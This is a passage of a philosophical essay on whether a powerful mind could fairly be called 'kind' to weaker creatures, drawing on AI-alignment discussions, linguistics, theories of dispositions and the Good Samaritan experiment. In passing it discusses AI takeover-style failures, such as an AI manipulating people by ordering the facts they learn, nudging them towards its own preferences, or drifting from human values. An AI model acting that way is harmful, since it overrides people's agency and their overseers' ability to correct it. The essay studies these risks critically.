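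Some objections to such accounts would limit that licence. Norlin (1995) summarises Rosati as arguing that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. Another critic argues that the informed self could reasonably want for us only what it would be rational for us to want, and that we would need some rational way of coming to want it. On this view, the informed self can't base its recommendation on knowledge it has no reliable way of passing on to us. A powerful helper would then have to offer reasons that the weaker party can follow. It could tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated, and show the villagers the last row of the table.

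A baby's idealised preferences are harder to work out, because a baby with complete knowledge and flawless reasoning would have little in common with the real one. We can guess that it would want the real baby to grow up, but the real baby's taste for milk and warmth gives us almost no basis for that guess.

Railton suggested that there might be a definite answer about what A+ wants because a large change in belief can come about through many limited ones, each with fairly predictable effects on desire. This works if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he called a big "if". When the order does matter, a mind that told the villagers only the truth could still have some control over what they end up wanting, by choosing which facts they learn first.

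People also adjust their wants to what they can get, like the fox in Aesop's fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster examined these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). They make contentment poor evidence of a good life, especially when the helper controls the alternatives. If a mind shrank the village's options year by year, people could stop wanting anything more than they had, and all their preferences would be satisfied. The mind could check for this by offering a wider choice and letting people try the alternatives before they decided. It could not ignore every want that circumstances have shaped, because hardly any would be left to satisfy.

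Paternalism is overriding someone's choice for their own good. John Stuart Mill thought it acceptable to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there was no time to warn him, because the man did not want to fall into the river. Many people who accept that case would object to stopping a man who knew about the danger and wanted to cross anyway. Mill also argued that ordinary people know their own circumstances and feelings far better than anyone else. That argument is weaker against a mind that understands Lonnie's body better than Lonnie does. But a choice can matter to people because it is theirs, and a much stronger helper is much harder to stop when it makes a mistake. A helper that took both points seriously would explain more and override less. It might make people wait before it granted an irreversible wish, which would protect many of Soares's teenagers from their own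 wishes.

### Leaving weak agents alone

Another participant asked Soares whether the worst case was leaving the aliens alone. A helper that fears ruining them can decline to give them any power or wisdom. Someone else in the thread proposed strict non-intervention as the roughest approximation to pseudokindness. The strong mind would treat the creatures and their surroundings as a closed system and set aside some computing power to keep it running indefinitely.

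This removes much of the difficulty of interpretation, because the mind doesn't have to choose between revealed and stated preferences. The baby grows up in the usual way, and nobody makes the villagers any offers. However, its proposer admitted that a closed system can destroy itself. Humans, for example, are building dangerous AI without outside help.

Some contact may therefore be worth the risk, and the proposal's author wanted a theory of which outside influences a given group could meet without being corrupted by them. The idea belongs to wider thinking about the boundaries, or "membranes", of agents. The author thought preferences were the wrong starting point because focusing on them encourages a helper to intervene wherever it could improve something, whereas a better helper would offer acceptable options and avoid manipulation. A participant in another discussion objected that someone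 can badly harm a person without crossing any obvious boundary, for example by killing the person's family. The participant then suggested that a boundary might extend over the things its owner cares about. But a mind would have to know what people care about to draw such a boundary, so it would still have to settle which preferences count.

Non-intervention also needs a baseline for what would have happened without the mind. If the mind in the valley built the sluice, keeping it shut in a drought is hardly leaving the ponies alone, because the water would otherwise have reached them. If the stream has always run dry in July, strict non-intervention means letting them go thirsty. As a minimum standard, non-intervention protects weak creatures from clumsy help and from slaughter, but it doesn't require any of the help people ordinarily expect from kindness.

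### Whether the words would keep their meaning

The discussion so far has used "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" in roughly their current sense. Habryka expected that he would find all four concepts terribly confused once he understood the world better, and he didn't expect their meaning to stay simple as an AI refined its concepts. He compared Christiano's position with that of someone from a pre-modern society who finds it odd that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people ignore the spirits because they no longer believe in them, not because they have become callous.

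"Existing" looks arbitrary to a mind that can create and copy other minds. Habryka thought it more likely than not that, after enough reflection, he would give no special consideration to beings who merely happened to be alive in 2022. On "preference", he said he didn't really know what it means for a rat to want something, and an AI might find human wants just as hard to pin down. It might then direct its concern at an idealised version of a human. He speculated that a language model's idealised human could be something far better than people are at producing internet text. "Weak" would cover almost everyone once one mind is stronger than all the others.

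Christiano took this partly as a prediction about people, and did not believe humanity would give up 99 percent of its kindness towards existing creatures if it had long enough to think. Another participant expected that most humans or aliens would, on reflection, want to preserve anyone who preferred to go on existing. Habryka replied that this missed his point, because the conventional notion of a preference was one of the things he expected to break down.

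Another reply was that no mind would knowingly revise itself if the results would horrify it, so an AI that initially felt anything close to kindness would steer its revision towards something recognisably kind. Habryka answered that he didn't expect his own reflection to feel horrifying from the inside, but that the AI's reflection would horrify him, because the AI would start from different assumptions and weigh its values differently. He gave the example of people who have reasoned their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. They endorse their conclusion, but he finds the process that led them to it deeply horrifying.

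Steering protects a mind from changes that it can foresee and would reject. It is less effective against a series of small revisions that are each acceptable at the time, so a mind could lead itself astray in the way the villagers were led. The mind might try to examine the whole series in advance, but that is difficult when the later revisions involve concepts it doesn't yet have.

The comparison with gods is less persuasive. People stopped making offerings to the spirits because they decided that the spirits did not exist, but a better theory of minds would hardly show that nobody is thirsty or afraid. Rivers still counted as water after chemists worked out what water is. Revised concepts tend to keep their clearest cases and change at the edges, so Habryka's argument is stronger for copies, babies and people who might exist but don't than for an adult asking a powerful mind not to kill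 her.

### How narrow the target is

Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the problem in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions or billions of others, and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. Then they list ways in which this could go wrong:

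- The AI grants any wish within a fixed budget, and humanity is gone the first time someone wishes for its destruction.
- It builds a small world that satisfies people's spite and vengeance along with their love.
- It governs by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It lets people grow and change, but nudges them towards its own strange preferences.
- It decides that all life forms count nearly equally, and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
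- It moves everyone into a simulation and leaves them to it, and the first people to master the controls become dictators for good.

They offer these as illustrations and expect no AI to start down this path. They conclude that caring about people in the right way is a small target, and that a near miss would probably be catastrophic.

A mind that asked in Christiano's way would avoid some of these outcomes. People living under the values of the 2020s would complain as they outgrew them, and if the AI consulted people before granting one person's wish for the end of humanity, nearly everyone would object. The dictators' subjects would object too, though a mind committed to non-intervention would do nothing for them. Asking would not help with the nematodes, because the AI would be asking the wrong creatures, or with the nudging, because people might agree to every nudge.

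A long list of ways to miss the target is also weak evidence that a mind is likely to miss it. A child who can spell writes "water" correctly even though there are nearly twelve million five-letter strings. How likely a mind is to miss depends on what is guiding it. Soares and Yudkowsky believe that present training methods are too coarse and indirect to guide an AI well, and their conclusion depends much more on that belief than on the number of bad outcomes. *Niceness is unnatural* is pessimistic, but it allows for the luckier possibility that large parts of human values have "pretty-wide basins" that engineers could get an AI into if they tried.

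Soares and Yudkowsky concede in a footnote that nobody would have to list every human desire and assign it a weight. An AI could in principle have the single goal of doing what people mean, or what they would be trying to do if they were wiser and knew more. They still think this would be very hard, because the AI would need the right notion of "humanity" and of what humans are trying to do. They think it matters much more whether the AI would let people correct its mistakes, and they expect that willingness to be hard to maintain as AIs become more capable. Still, the concession makes the target less intricate than the list suggests, since a mind that cared about getting people's wishes right could work out most of the details for itself.

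How hard it is for a mind to be kind in the way we want also depends on which of our preferences it must satisfy. One participant in the 2023 thread remarked that not wanting to die is such a simple and deep-rooted human goal that almost any way of judging our desires should identify it. Most people act as if they want to live, say they do, and would still want to on reflection. There is much less agreement about how children should develop, which of our nastier wishes anyone should grant, and how far people may change before they have lost something. Soares and Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives much stronger reason to doubt that a slightly caring AI would give people a wonderful future than to expect it to kill them.

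## Deciding whether the word "kind" applies

Mind A is either kind or indifferent, so someone who knew it perfectly would never call it slightly kind. The 0.01 is the observer's credence that A is kind. Similarly, a mushroom picker who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a mushroom is deadly doesn't believe that it is slightly poisonous. If the credence measured A's kindness, two observers with different evidence could give A two different amounts of kindness at once. The observer should say that A is probably not kind.

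Doubt about the facts also differs from doubt about the word "kind". An observer could know everything about Mind C, including exactly how many litres it would give up, and still hesitate to call it kind. Studying C or Mind B for longer would not settle the question, because we need to know what the word requires.

### "Tall" and "wet"

"Kind" is a gradable adjective, like "tall" and "wet", because one person can be kinder than another. Linguists usually treat such adjectives as placing things on a scale, and the plain form indicates where on the scale a thing lies. They call adjectives like "tall" relative. "Tall" means above some standard in the middle of the scale, and that standard changes with the comparison class, the group we have in mind, so a tall five-year-old would be a very short basketball player. They call adjectives like "wet" and "full" absolute. "Wet", read strictly, means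 having any water on it at all, and "full" means as full as possible.

If "kind" works like "wet", any amount is enough, so Mind C is kind because its weight is above zero, and a mind with a weight of one trillionth would be kind too. If "kind" works like "tall", a mind has to pass some threshold to count as kind, and C may be far below it.

In *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017) apply the tests linguists use to separate adjectives like "open" from adjectives like "tall" to moral words such as "generous", "ethical" and "cruel". It is contradictory to say that a door is ajar but not open, because any gap makes a door open. But we can say without contradiction that Matheus has some height but isn't tall. Moral adjectives behave like "tall" on this test, since someone can say that eating animals has some degree of cruelty but isn't cruel. "Kind" seems to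 behave the same way, since we can say that a grudging favour had a little kindness in it but wasn't kind.

Comparisons give much the same result. A shirt that is dirtier than a jacket must be dirty, but Natalia can be taller than Matheus without being tall. "Kind" works like "tall" here, since one prison guard can be kinder than another when neither is kind.

Two further tests gave evidence against the relative reading. Adding a comparison class usually moves the standard for a relative adjective, as "for a five-year-old" does for "tall". With moral adjectives it sounds odd or suggests that the plain word doesn't apply, as "kind for a bailiff" may suggest that the bailiff isn't kind. The second test used words like "slightly" and "perfectly". "Perfectly ethical" and "slightly unethical" are natural English but "slightly ethical" is not, and Faroldi and Soria Ruiz cite a proposal by the linguist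 Christopher Kennedy that adjectives whose scales have this kind of end point are absolute. Similarly, "slightly unkind" sounds natural and "slightly kind" does not.

Their explanation is that moral adjectives have several dimensions, as "healthy" does. A perfectly healthy person is healthy in every respect, while a slightly sick person is sick in some respect. Positive words of this type tend to apply only when someone meets the standard on every dimension, while negative words often apply when someone meets it on just one. They conclude that moral adjectives are probably relative, with a standard that does not change when someone mentions a comparison class.

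They call these results preliminary, and the evidence is mostly their own judgments about sample sentences. But the results fit an ordinary case, that of a landlord who would evict a family in January to gain a penny, but would not do it for nothing. He gives the family's welfare some weight, so he would be kind if "kind" worked like "wet", but nobody would call him kind. A defender of the "wet" reading might reply that we also overlook traces of water, since a dried towel still holds some moisture and nobody calls it wet. If so, even "wet" requires a noticeable amount in everyday use, and C has to clear a threshold.

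C does well on several dimensions of kindness. It helps the ponies for their own sake, it aims at what they actually want, and its concern never lapses. Its only weakness is that it would give up very little for them. If a mind must meet a minimum on every dimension to count as kind, C's strengths can't make up for that weakness. The word "cruel" may apply more easily. If C gave a weight of one millionth to watching the ponies suffer, many people would readily call it slightly cruel, though they would hesitate to call it kind for giving the same weight to helping them.

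Faroldi and Soria Ruiz also argue that moral adjectives can't always have a ratio scale, one with a true zero on which "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for length. Sometimes the moral value of two things together differs from the sum of their separate values. So if a mind gives a millionth of its resources, it's far from clear that we can call it a millionth as kind as one that gives everything.

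If naming a low comparison class doesn't lower the bar, a speaker who calls an AI "kind for a superintelligence" has not yet called it kind. Numerical ratings are harder to interpret. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime*, a paper on measuring moral judgment, warns that ratings on a labelled scale are meaningful only relative to other things, just as a dog may be big among house pets and small among mammals. Someone who has just been reading about minds that turn people into raw material might give C eight out of ten for kindness, while someone who has been thinking about a good nurse might give it one.

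### How often is often enough

"Kind" also describes what a mind is disposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it seems a thing can have a disposition without ever showing it. A glass that never leaves its box is still fragile, and a mind that never met a creature in need could still be kind.

A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile even though it would survive a blow, so "fragile" can't simply mean "would break if struck". Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, accept that such cases are a problem for simple "if" statements, and add five more problems. In one, the Achilles' heel, a sturdy block has a single weak spot and would shatter only if hit there at a certain angle. If the next blow happened to be that one, "it would break if struck" would be true of the block, though the block is not fragile. Simple "if" statements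 also have no degrees, whereas one thing can be more fragile than another.

Manley and Wasserman propose instead that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A wine glass would break in a great many of the ways it might be struck, while the block would break in almost none. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter (2011) argues that each case must be described as specifically as possible, covering the entire situation.

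That requirement is hard to apply to mind B. Suppose another mind helps the ponies only when the wind is in the north-east, which happens in one summer out of a hundred. A complete description of a summer includes the wind, so it settles whether this mind would help, and it would help in one percent of cases. For B, even a complete description leaves the outcome open. We can say only that B might help in any particular summer, so on a strict count it would help in zero percent of cases. The natural solution is to count chances, treating each summer as a hundredth of a case. B then also scores one percent.

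Some words apply even when the behavior they describe happens only one percent of the time. A dog that bites one visitor in a hundred is dangerous, and an aircraft bolt that snaps on one flight in a hundred is far too weak. But a swimmer who would rescue only one drowning child in a hundred, when she could easily rescue them all, is not kind. Words that warn, such as "cruel", seem to apply to much rarer behavior than words that praise, such as "kind". This makes sense if people use such words to decide whom to rely on, since a visitor needs to know that a dog occasionally bites, but a drowning child can't count on a swimmer who rarely helps.

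In *Potentiality*, Vetter starts instead from potentials, such as a person's potential to run a mile in under four minutes, and treats dispositions such as solubility and fragility as a special case. To describe a potential, we say what a thing can do and don't need to specify a trigger. In a later reply to critics, Vetter explains that potentials come in degrees, with ordinary dispositions such as fragility near the lower end and those that encode laws of nature at the top. The Golden Gate Bridge can break, so it has some potential to break, but too little for us to call it fragile.

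On this account, B has a potential to help the ponies for their own sake, and a thermostat has none. The theory of potentials doesn't specify how much potential a mind needs to count as kind. The swimmer example suggests that "kind" is closer to "reliable" than to "fragile", so a modest degree of helpfulness may not be enough for kindness, even though a modest degree of breakability is enough for fragility.

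We might say that B sometimes does kind things without being kind. As Doris explains in *Character and Consistency*, Aristotle thought that genuinely virtuous action comes from a "firm and unchangeable character", so someone who does a kind thing from a passing motive is not yet acting as a kind person does. B's character is unchangeable in one sense, because its chance of helping will always be one percent, but it has no firm inclination to help.

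### Help that would still have come

Philip Pettit's book *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) gives a reason to care about what a helper would do in circumstances that never arise. In a review of the book, Hurley lists kindness among what Pettit calls rich goods, along with friendship, honesty, justice and respect. Each involves a "thin" benefit, such as telling the truth, which the person must provide robustly. An honest man who tells you the truth today would also have told it if it had embarrassed him, whereas an opportunist who tells it because it suits him might lie to you tomorrow.

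*Defending The Robust Demands of the Good*, Pettit's (2018) reply to his critics, restates the conditions under which he requires a kind person to help. The need must be pressing, no weightier consideration may trump it, and nothing, such as an obstacle or a breakdown, may excuse the helper. Unlikely situations that meet these conditions matter as much as likely ones. Pettit borrows an example from a play by Oscar Wilde, in which a woman loves a man partly for his name. Her love would be worth less if she would not have loved him had he been called Jack, however unlikely that name was.

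On Pettit's view, the help with the greater expected benefit may not be kindness. For example, one farmer would water some ponies every summer unless he fell seriously ill, which happens about one year in twenty. Another would water them unless a pony annoyed him, but these ponies are placid, and the chance of that is only one in a thousand. The ponies can expect more water from the second farmer, but on this view only the first is giving them kindness, because illness would excuse him, while the second's help depends on his mood.

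Pettit defends this indifference to probability by distinguishing natural dangers from those that depend on another person's will. We want to make natural harms less likely, which is why we welcome vaccines, but with other people we also want security against a change of mind, even an improbable one. A kind person rules out certain options when deliberating, which the second farmer has not done.

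Mind C's help is robust only while it requires almost no sacrifice. C might say that its fountains matter more than the ponies' thirst, but Pettit can't accept that, because he thinks these goods require people to overcome self-interest. He also thinks it is better to give a benefit more robustly, even for someone who falls short of the full standard, so C's help is worth more than accidental help. Pettit thinks that breaking a promise to avoid a slight inconvenience is worse than breaking it to avoid serious trouble. By the same reasoning, a mind that lets the ponies go thirsty to make a fountain a little taller does worse than one that does so because it needs the water to put out a fire.

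It is harder to say whether B is kind. In a summer when B cares, it might have gone on helping even if the sluice had been stiff or the water scarce. Pettit says that security across the situations possible at one time doesn't strictly require security in the future, since the disposition may not last. On that view, B could give the ponies real kindness for one July. But this depends on when the alternatives we imagine begin. B's help is robust if they begin after its concern has arisen. If they begin a moment earlier, B might easily never have helped, and nothing in the situation would have trumped or excused the failure.

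Hurley doubts that robustness captures what is valuable about these goods. He imagines that someone has permanently conditioned a stranger, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to favour him more dependably than his friends do. Hurley might be glad of the favours, but he would not think he had gained a friend. The case is less decisive for kindness than for friendship, which needs a shared history. If the conditioning made the stranger care about people, we might well call him kind and still deplore the conditioning. If it only made him perform the favours, his help would be robust but not kind. Robustness is therefore not enough for kindness, which also depends on motive.

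Pettit has answered two related criticisms. Benjamin Ferguson objected that a wish to be less vulnerable can't explain why we value love, because someone's love might make us safer with them and still be unwelcome, and because we also value loving other people. Sven Nyholm objected that Pettit had turned love into a replaceable means of getting care. Pettit replied that both had misread him, partly through his own fault. He had never tried to explain why love is valuable, only why people who value it care about improbable situations. Similarly, keeping a promise is good once someone has made it, but that doesn't show that making it was good. He also denied that love is a replaceable means, because acting from love secures care in the way that having the right antibodies makes someone immune, and nothing else could take its place. But he agreed with Nyholm that love includes much more than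 a robust disposition to care, which largely answers Hurley's point about the stranger.

Hurley's other objection is to the exceptions Pettit allows. Pettit is a consequentialist, who judges right action by its outcomes. He wants people to act from honesty or kindness as a rule, and to depart from it only when the greater good requires it. Hurley answers that if people suspend their honesty whenever a lie would do more good, they were never honest in Pettit's sense. By the same reasoning, a mind that is kind to the ponies only until it finds a better use for the valley was never kind in that sense. *Consequentialism and Robust Goods* (2019) objects more broadly that Pettit's theory implies very implausible judgements of value. One can reject his consequentialism, though, and still accept that kindness has to survive some changes of circumstance, even if it remains unclear how many.

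### Forty seminarians and a man in a doorway

If being kind required helping in every circumstance where the need remained, very few people might qualify. In December 1970, two psychologists at Princeton University tested how easily circumstances stop people from being helpful (Darley and Batson, 1973, *From Jerusalem to Jericho*). They recruited students at Princeton Theological Seminary for what they described as a study of religious education and vocations. Each student prepared a short talk in one building and then walked to another to record it. Some were to talk about the jobs that seminary graduates do best, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a robbery victim after two religious officials have passed him by.

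An assistant told some students that they were late and had better hurry, told others to go straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each passed a shabbily dressed man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. The man worked for the experimenters and scored each student from 0, for failing to notice that he might need help, to 5, for refusing to leave him or insisting on taking him somewhere.

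| What the assistant said | Students who offered help | Numbers implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 63 percent | 5 of 8 |
| Go straight over | 45 percent | 10 of 22 |
| Late already | 10 percent | 1 of 10 |

Sixteen of the forty students offered some kind of help, direct or indirect. Being in a hurry had a statistically significant effect on whether they helped, but the topic of the talk did not. Several times, a student on his way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the victim.

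The groups were very small, and an error in assigning students left more than half of them in the middle group. If two more of the late students had stopped, their rate would have been 30 percent. The finding that thinking about the parable makes no difference is weaker still. Of the students who were to speak on the parable, 53 percent helped, against 29 percent of the others. That gap could be chance, but forty people are too few to rule out a real effect.

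Almost all of the hurried students in Darley and Batson's study remembered the man afterwards as possibly in need, but many had not seen him that way as they walked past, apparently because the rush had narrowed their attention. Others arrived looking anxious, as though they had chosen not to stop and felt uneasy about it. They were late for someone who was relying on them, so Darley and Batson attributed their behaviour to "conflict, rather than callousness". In Pettit's terms, the students who failed to take in what they saw may have an excuse, and those who felt torn may have thought that a promise to the experimenter mattered more than the man's need. The excuse seems better than the promise, since avoiding a few minutes' delay to a recording is a poor reason to leave someone who may be seriously ill.

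A higher score on the scale does not always mean more kindness, even when the helper goes to more trouble. The students who scored 5 offered the most help, but the man had told them that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest. Some stayed until he had asked them several times to leave, and he grew increasingly panicky that the next student would arrive. They had settled on a plan, such as taking him for coffee or telling him about the strength to be found in Christ, and little that he said changed it.

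### Whether people have a kind character at all

The seminary study became standard evidence for situationism, the view that circumstances explain much more of our behaviour than character does. In *Lack of Character*, Doris (2002) argues that decades of experiments count against the common expectation that a good person will behave well even under heavy pressure. A review of the book describes two more of these experiments. In one, 87 percent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a woman who dropped her papers, compared with 4 percent of those who had found nothing. In the other, the share of people who responded to an apparent emergency fell from 70 percent to 7 percent when two passive bystanders were present.

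A difference of 83 percentage points is a lot to attribute to a dime, and any single result that large is reason for caution. But Doris's argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. If small and morally irrelevant details often decide whether people help, few of us are compassionate in the broad way that the word suggests. Doris suggests that our traits are mostly local. A man might reliably help colleagues in a quiet office but not strangers on a busy street.

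Christian Miller agrees that compassion is rare but does not think character is broken into small pieces. According to a review of his book *Moral Character*, he thinks most people are neither good enough for virtue nor bad enough for vice, and have "mixed traits" that ordinary language has no name for. In *Character and Moral Psychology* (2014), he treats these as global traits that make people act consistently across situations, though sometimes well and sometimes badly. An extract from his work in Princeton Alumni Weekly describes shoppers who walked around, and in some cases over, a dying man named Walter Vance. Miller warns against dismissing them as unusually heartless, since many of us would probably have done the same.

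On Miller's view, someone who helps when relaxed but walks on when rushed may have one stable character that responds to both conditions. Doris would say that this person has several local traits. Both views fit the seminary results, and both philosophers would deny that most people are kind in a demanding sense.

Other philosophers defend traits more directly, and *Virtue, Character and Situation* (Webber 2006) answers the argument for local traits. If a trait is a fixed link between a stimulus and a response, anyone who walks past a man in distress lacks compassion. But a trait may instead be an inclination that competes with others, in which case a compassionate seminarian can feel a strong pull towards the man and a stronger one towards keeping his appointment. The students who arrived upset fit that description well. Defenders in Aristotle's tradition can also point out that they always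 thought virtue hard to achieve, so it doesn't surprise them that most people fall short in an experiment.

Another reply is statistical: Darley and Batson saw each student only once, and one occasion is very little evidence of anyone's character. Suppose one man helps on 60 percent of occasions and another on 40 percent. On any one occasion, there is only a 36 percent chance that the first man helps and the second doesn't, and nearly half the time they do the same thing. Over fifty occasions, the first man has about a 97 percent chance of helping more often. Also, the personality measures that failed to predict who would stop measured religious outlook, which differs considerably from kindness.

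For the same reason, the study can't distinguish a group of people like Mind B from a mix of kind and indifferent people. If every student had a 40 percent chance of stopping, about sixteen would stop. The number would be the same if sixteen always stopped and the others never did. D'Cruz (2024), in a review of Doris's *Character Trouble*, notes that the debate has changed in the two decades since *Lack of Character* appeared. But few people on either side would expect everyone with a reputation for kindness to have stopped in that alley.

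People still call one another kind. They may be wrong most of the time, as Miller's view implies, or the everyday standard may allow for a good deal of hurry and distraction. The second explanation is more charitable to speakers, but it leaves the standard vague, so a listener may assume a stricter one than the speaker meant.

### A test with three blanks

To avoid much of this trouble, anyone deciding whether it is fair to call a mind kind should first specify whom they are comparing it with, in what range of circumstances it is kind, and how much it would give up to be kind.

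A comparison with human kindness should specify who is being helped as well as who is helping. People who would do almost anything for a neighbour's child may do almost nothing for a cow, so a mind could be much less kind than people are to one another and still be as kind as they are to livestock. Christiano put the share that humanity gives to weak creatures in general at well over a millionth, so a mind that gave exactly a millionth would be less kind than people are, even by that lower standard.

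The range should cover the situations the weak creatures are likely to meet, along with unlikely ones in which only the helper's mood or convenience has changed. It can leave out real emergencies and incapacity if the speaker lists them in advance. Otherwise, any failure to help can be called an exception. It also helps to ask what happens if the same situation occurs again, a test that B already fails.

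We can find the point at which a mind stops helping by imagining that help takes more and more of its resources. If help is all or nothing, and the value C places on its other goals is linear in resources, C stops helping when help would take more than about a millionth of what it has. For someone living on £30,000 a year, that is 3 pence. Expressing the limit as a fraction lets us compare minds with very different resources, although the creatures who need help will also want to know how much help that fraction would provide.

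| | Range in which it helps | Cost at which help stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mind A, if it is kind | Every dry summer | Only after real trouble |
| Mind B | About one dry summer in a hundred, with nothing to mark which | High when it cares, nothing when it doesn't |
| Mind C | Any dry summer in which the water has almost no other use | About a millionth of its resources |
| The seminarians, as a group | Mostly when they had time to spare | For most, a few minutes' lateness |

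It is fair to call a mind "kind" if it treats creatures of that sort at least as well as a decent person would, across the range of situations, including when helping means giving up as much as it usually does. People will disagree about what a decent person would do for a pony, and the test won't settle that. But neither B nor C is a borderline case. B leaves the sluice shut in ninety-nine dry summers out of a hundred for no reason, and C won't help if it means giving up even an amount that almost anyone would give up without noticing. If A is kind, it passes easily. Someone who still wants to call C kind can say that in every dry summer it is kinder than an indifferent mind, as long as helping takes no more than a millionth of what it owns. That is true, and a listener would know not to rely on C once the water had any other use.

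## Telling care for its own sake from care for the sake of something else

Mind D waters the ponies so that they will graze down the brush around its buildings. It opens the sluice every dry summer and would go to a good deal of trouble to do so, because a fire would destroy things it values. If we hesitate to call D kind, it is because of its motive. But a mind that loved the ponies might open and close the sluice on the same days, so we need a way to tell the two apart.

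The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains the difference by describing how one desire gives rise to another. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the bar on Main Street is the best place to get one comes to want to go there. This second desire is instrumental, because it depends on the desire for espresso and the belief about where to get it. Some desires must be ultimate, meaning they don't arise from other desires in this way, because otherwise the chain would run in a circle or never end. Terminal care is an ultimate desire for another's good.

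### Taking away the other reason

This suggests testing whether the agent would still want the other's good if it believed that this would not serve its further goal. Suppose D learns that its buildings can no longer burn, while the ponies are as thirsty and the water as plentiful as before. If D loses all interest in the herd, its care was probably instrumental. If it still wants them to drink, some of its care seems to be terminal.

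An ordinary summer can't settle the matter, because very different motives lead to the same behaviour. They come apart only as circumstances change, and each column below adds a change to the one before it:

| What moves the mind | Ordinary dry summer | The buildings can't burn | Nobody is watching | The sluice jams, but buckets would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ponies' good | Waters them | Waters them | Waters them | Fetches buckets |
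| Fear of fire | Waters them | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| A good name | Waters them | Waters them | Stops | Stops |
| Habit | Waters them | Waters them | Waters them | Keeps turning the wheel |

More of the same evidence doesn't help distinguish two motives that lead to the same behavior equally often. Suppose an observer thinks that love of the ponies and fear of fire are equally likely motives, and that either would lead a mind to open the sluice in 99 ordinary summers out of 100. After a century of ordinary summers, the observer should still think them equally likely. Suppose the buildings are then made fireproof, and that a loving mind would have a 95 percent chance of opening the sluice that year and a fearful one a 5 percent chance. A single opening would then make love 19 times as likely as fear, but it wouldn't help rule out habit or a wish for a good reputation.

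### Where the test misleads

The test depends on what an agent wants, but observers usually see only what it does. Suppose D must give up 5 units of whatever it values to water the herd, while protection from fire is worth 8 to it and the ponies' comfort is worth 3 for its own sake. D opens the sluice. Once the buildings can't burn, D would give up 5 units to gain only 3, so it stops, though it still wants the ponies to drink. An observer who watched only the sluice would wrongly conclude that D had never cared about them. The observer could discover the mixed motive by reducing what D must give up, since D would open the sluice again for anything less than 3 units.

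Care for its own sake can also depend on conditions. A man may love a friend for her own sake and stop loving her when she betrays him. His love depended on her loyalty, but he did not love her in order to get it. Korsgaard's mink coat is a similar case. If D had grown fond of the ponies as fellow workers, its fondness might fade when the work ended. The test would then wrongly count the work as the goal of D's fondness, when it was only a condition.

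Habits cause the opposite mistake. The psychologists Gęsiarz and Crockett, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argue that some helping comes from a system that repeats whatever brought rewards in the past, even where the rewards have stopped, and some from innate responses that helped our ancestors reproduce. A mind that has watered a herd for forty summers may keep doing so out of habit, without any desire for the ponies' good. The jammed sluice helps distinguish habit from care, because a mind that wants the ponies to drink will look for another way to get water to them.

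The test has a different problem with Mind E, which waters the ponies as part of a plan for a wiser and gentler herd. If E came to believe that the herd could never improve, it might not care whether the ponies had water this July. The test would then classify its care as instrumental, although the foals are part of what E wants, not a means to it. Similarly, Langton's Rudolph might put his wedding ring away if he stopped valuing his marriage, though the ring was never a means to anything. So when care disappears along with a further goal, we can infer that the care depended on that goal, but not that its object was a means to it.

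### Whether every desire is selfish

Psychological egoists think nobody would pass a fair version of the test, because they believe all our ultimate desires are for our own benefit. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson quotes La Rochefoucauld, who called even the most disinterested love "but a kind of bargain". If psychological egoism is true, every human being is like Mind D, except that we ultimately want pleasure or safety instead of fireproof buildings.

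Joseph Butler, an English bishop and philosopher, answered this view in sermons published in 1726. Egoists often point out that people get pleasure from helping, and infer that they help for the pleasure. Butler replied that the pleasure depends on an earlier desire for something other than pleasure. People enjoy eating food, but not swallowing stones, because they have an appetite for food. Similarly, a woman would not be delighted that her neighbour had recovered unless she already wanted the neighbour to recover.

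Butler also pointed to revenge. People sometimes ruin themselves to hurt an enemy, and the harm they want is neither their own good nor anyone else's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* makes the related point that a desire is egoistic only if it is exclusively about one's own well-being. So a desire isn't egoistic just because it is one's own.

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out a gap in the argument from pleasure. Even if we enjoy food because we wanted it, we might have wanted it only to end the discomfort of hunger. Likewise, the neighbour's friend might have wanted her to recover only because worrying was unpleasant. Butler showed that pleasure in helping is no evidence of selfishness, but not that anyone's care is terminal.

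Revenge challenges egoism more directly, but refuting egoism wouldn't show that people care about one another either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other ultimate desires that are neither egoistic nor altruistic, including desires to do one's duty, to obey God and to preserve great works of art. A man who visits his sick aunt purely out of duty is ultimately seeking neither his own good nor hers.

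### Why evolution might favour love

Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers an organism's own reproductive success and raises another's, so even an organism without a mind can be altruistic. A parent who loves her children for their own sake usually isn't an altruist in this sense, because helping them spreads her own genes. So natural selection could favour caring about others for their own sake even if it never favoured biological altruism.

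Sober and Wilson argued that evolution probably did produce parents who care about their children for the children's own sake. They compared two possible kinds of parent. One wants her children to be safe, and helps as soon as she believes they are in danger. The other wants only to feel good and avoid feeling bad. She helps only if she believes the children are in danger, feels bad about it, and believes that helping them will make her feel better. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each step works 95 percent of the time. The loving parent fails to help in 5 percent of emergencies, while the pleasure-seeking parent, who needs all three steps, fails in about 14 percent.

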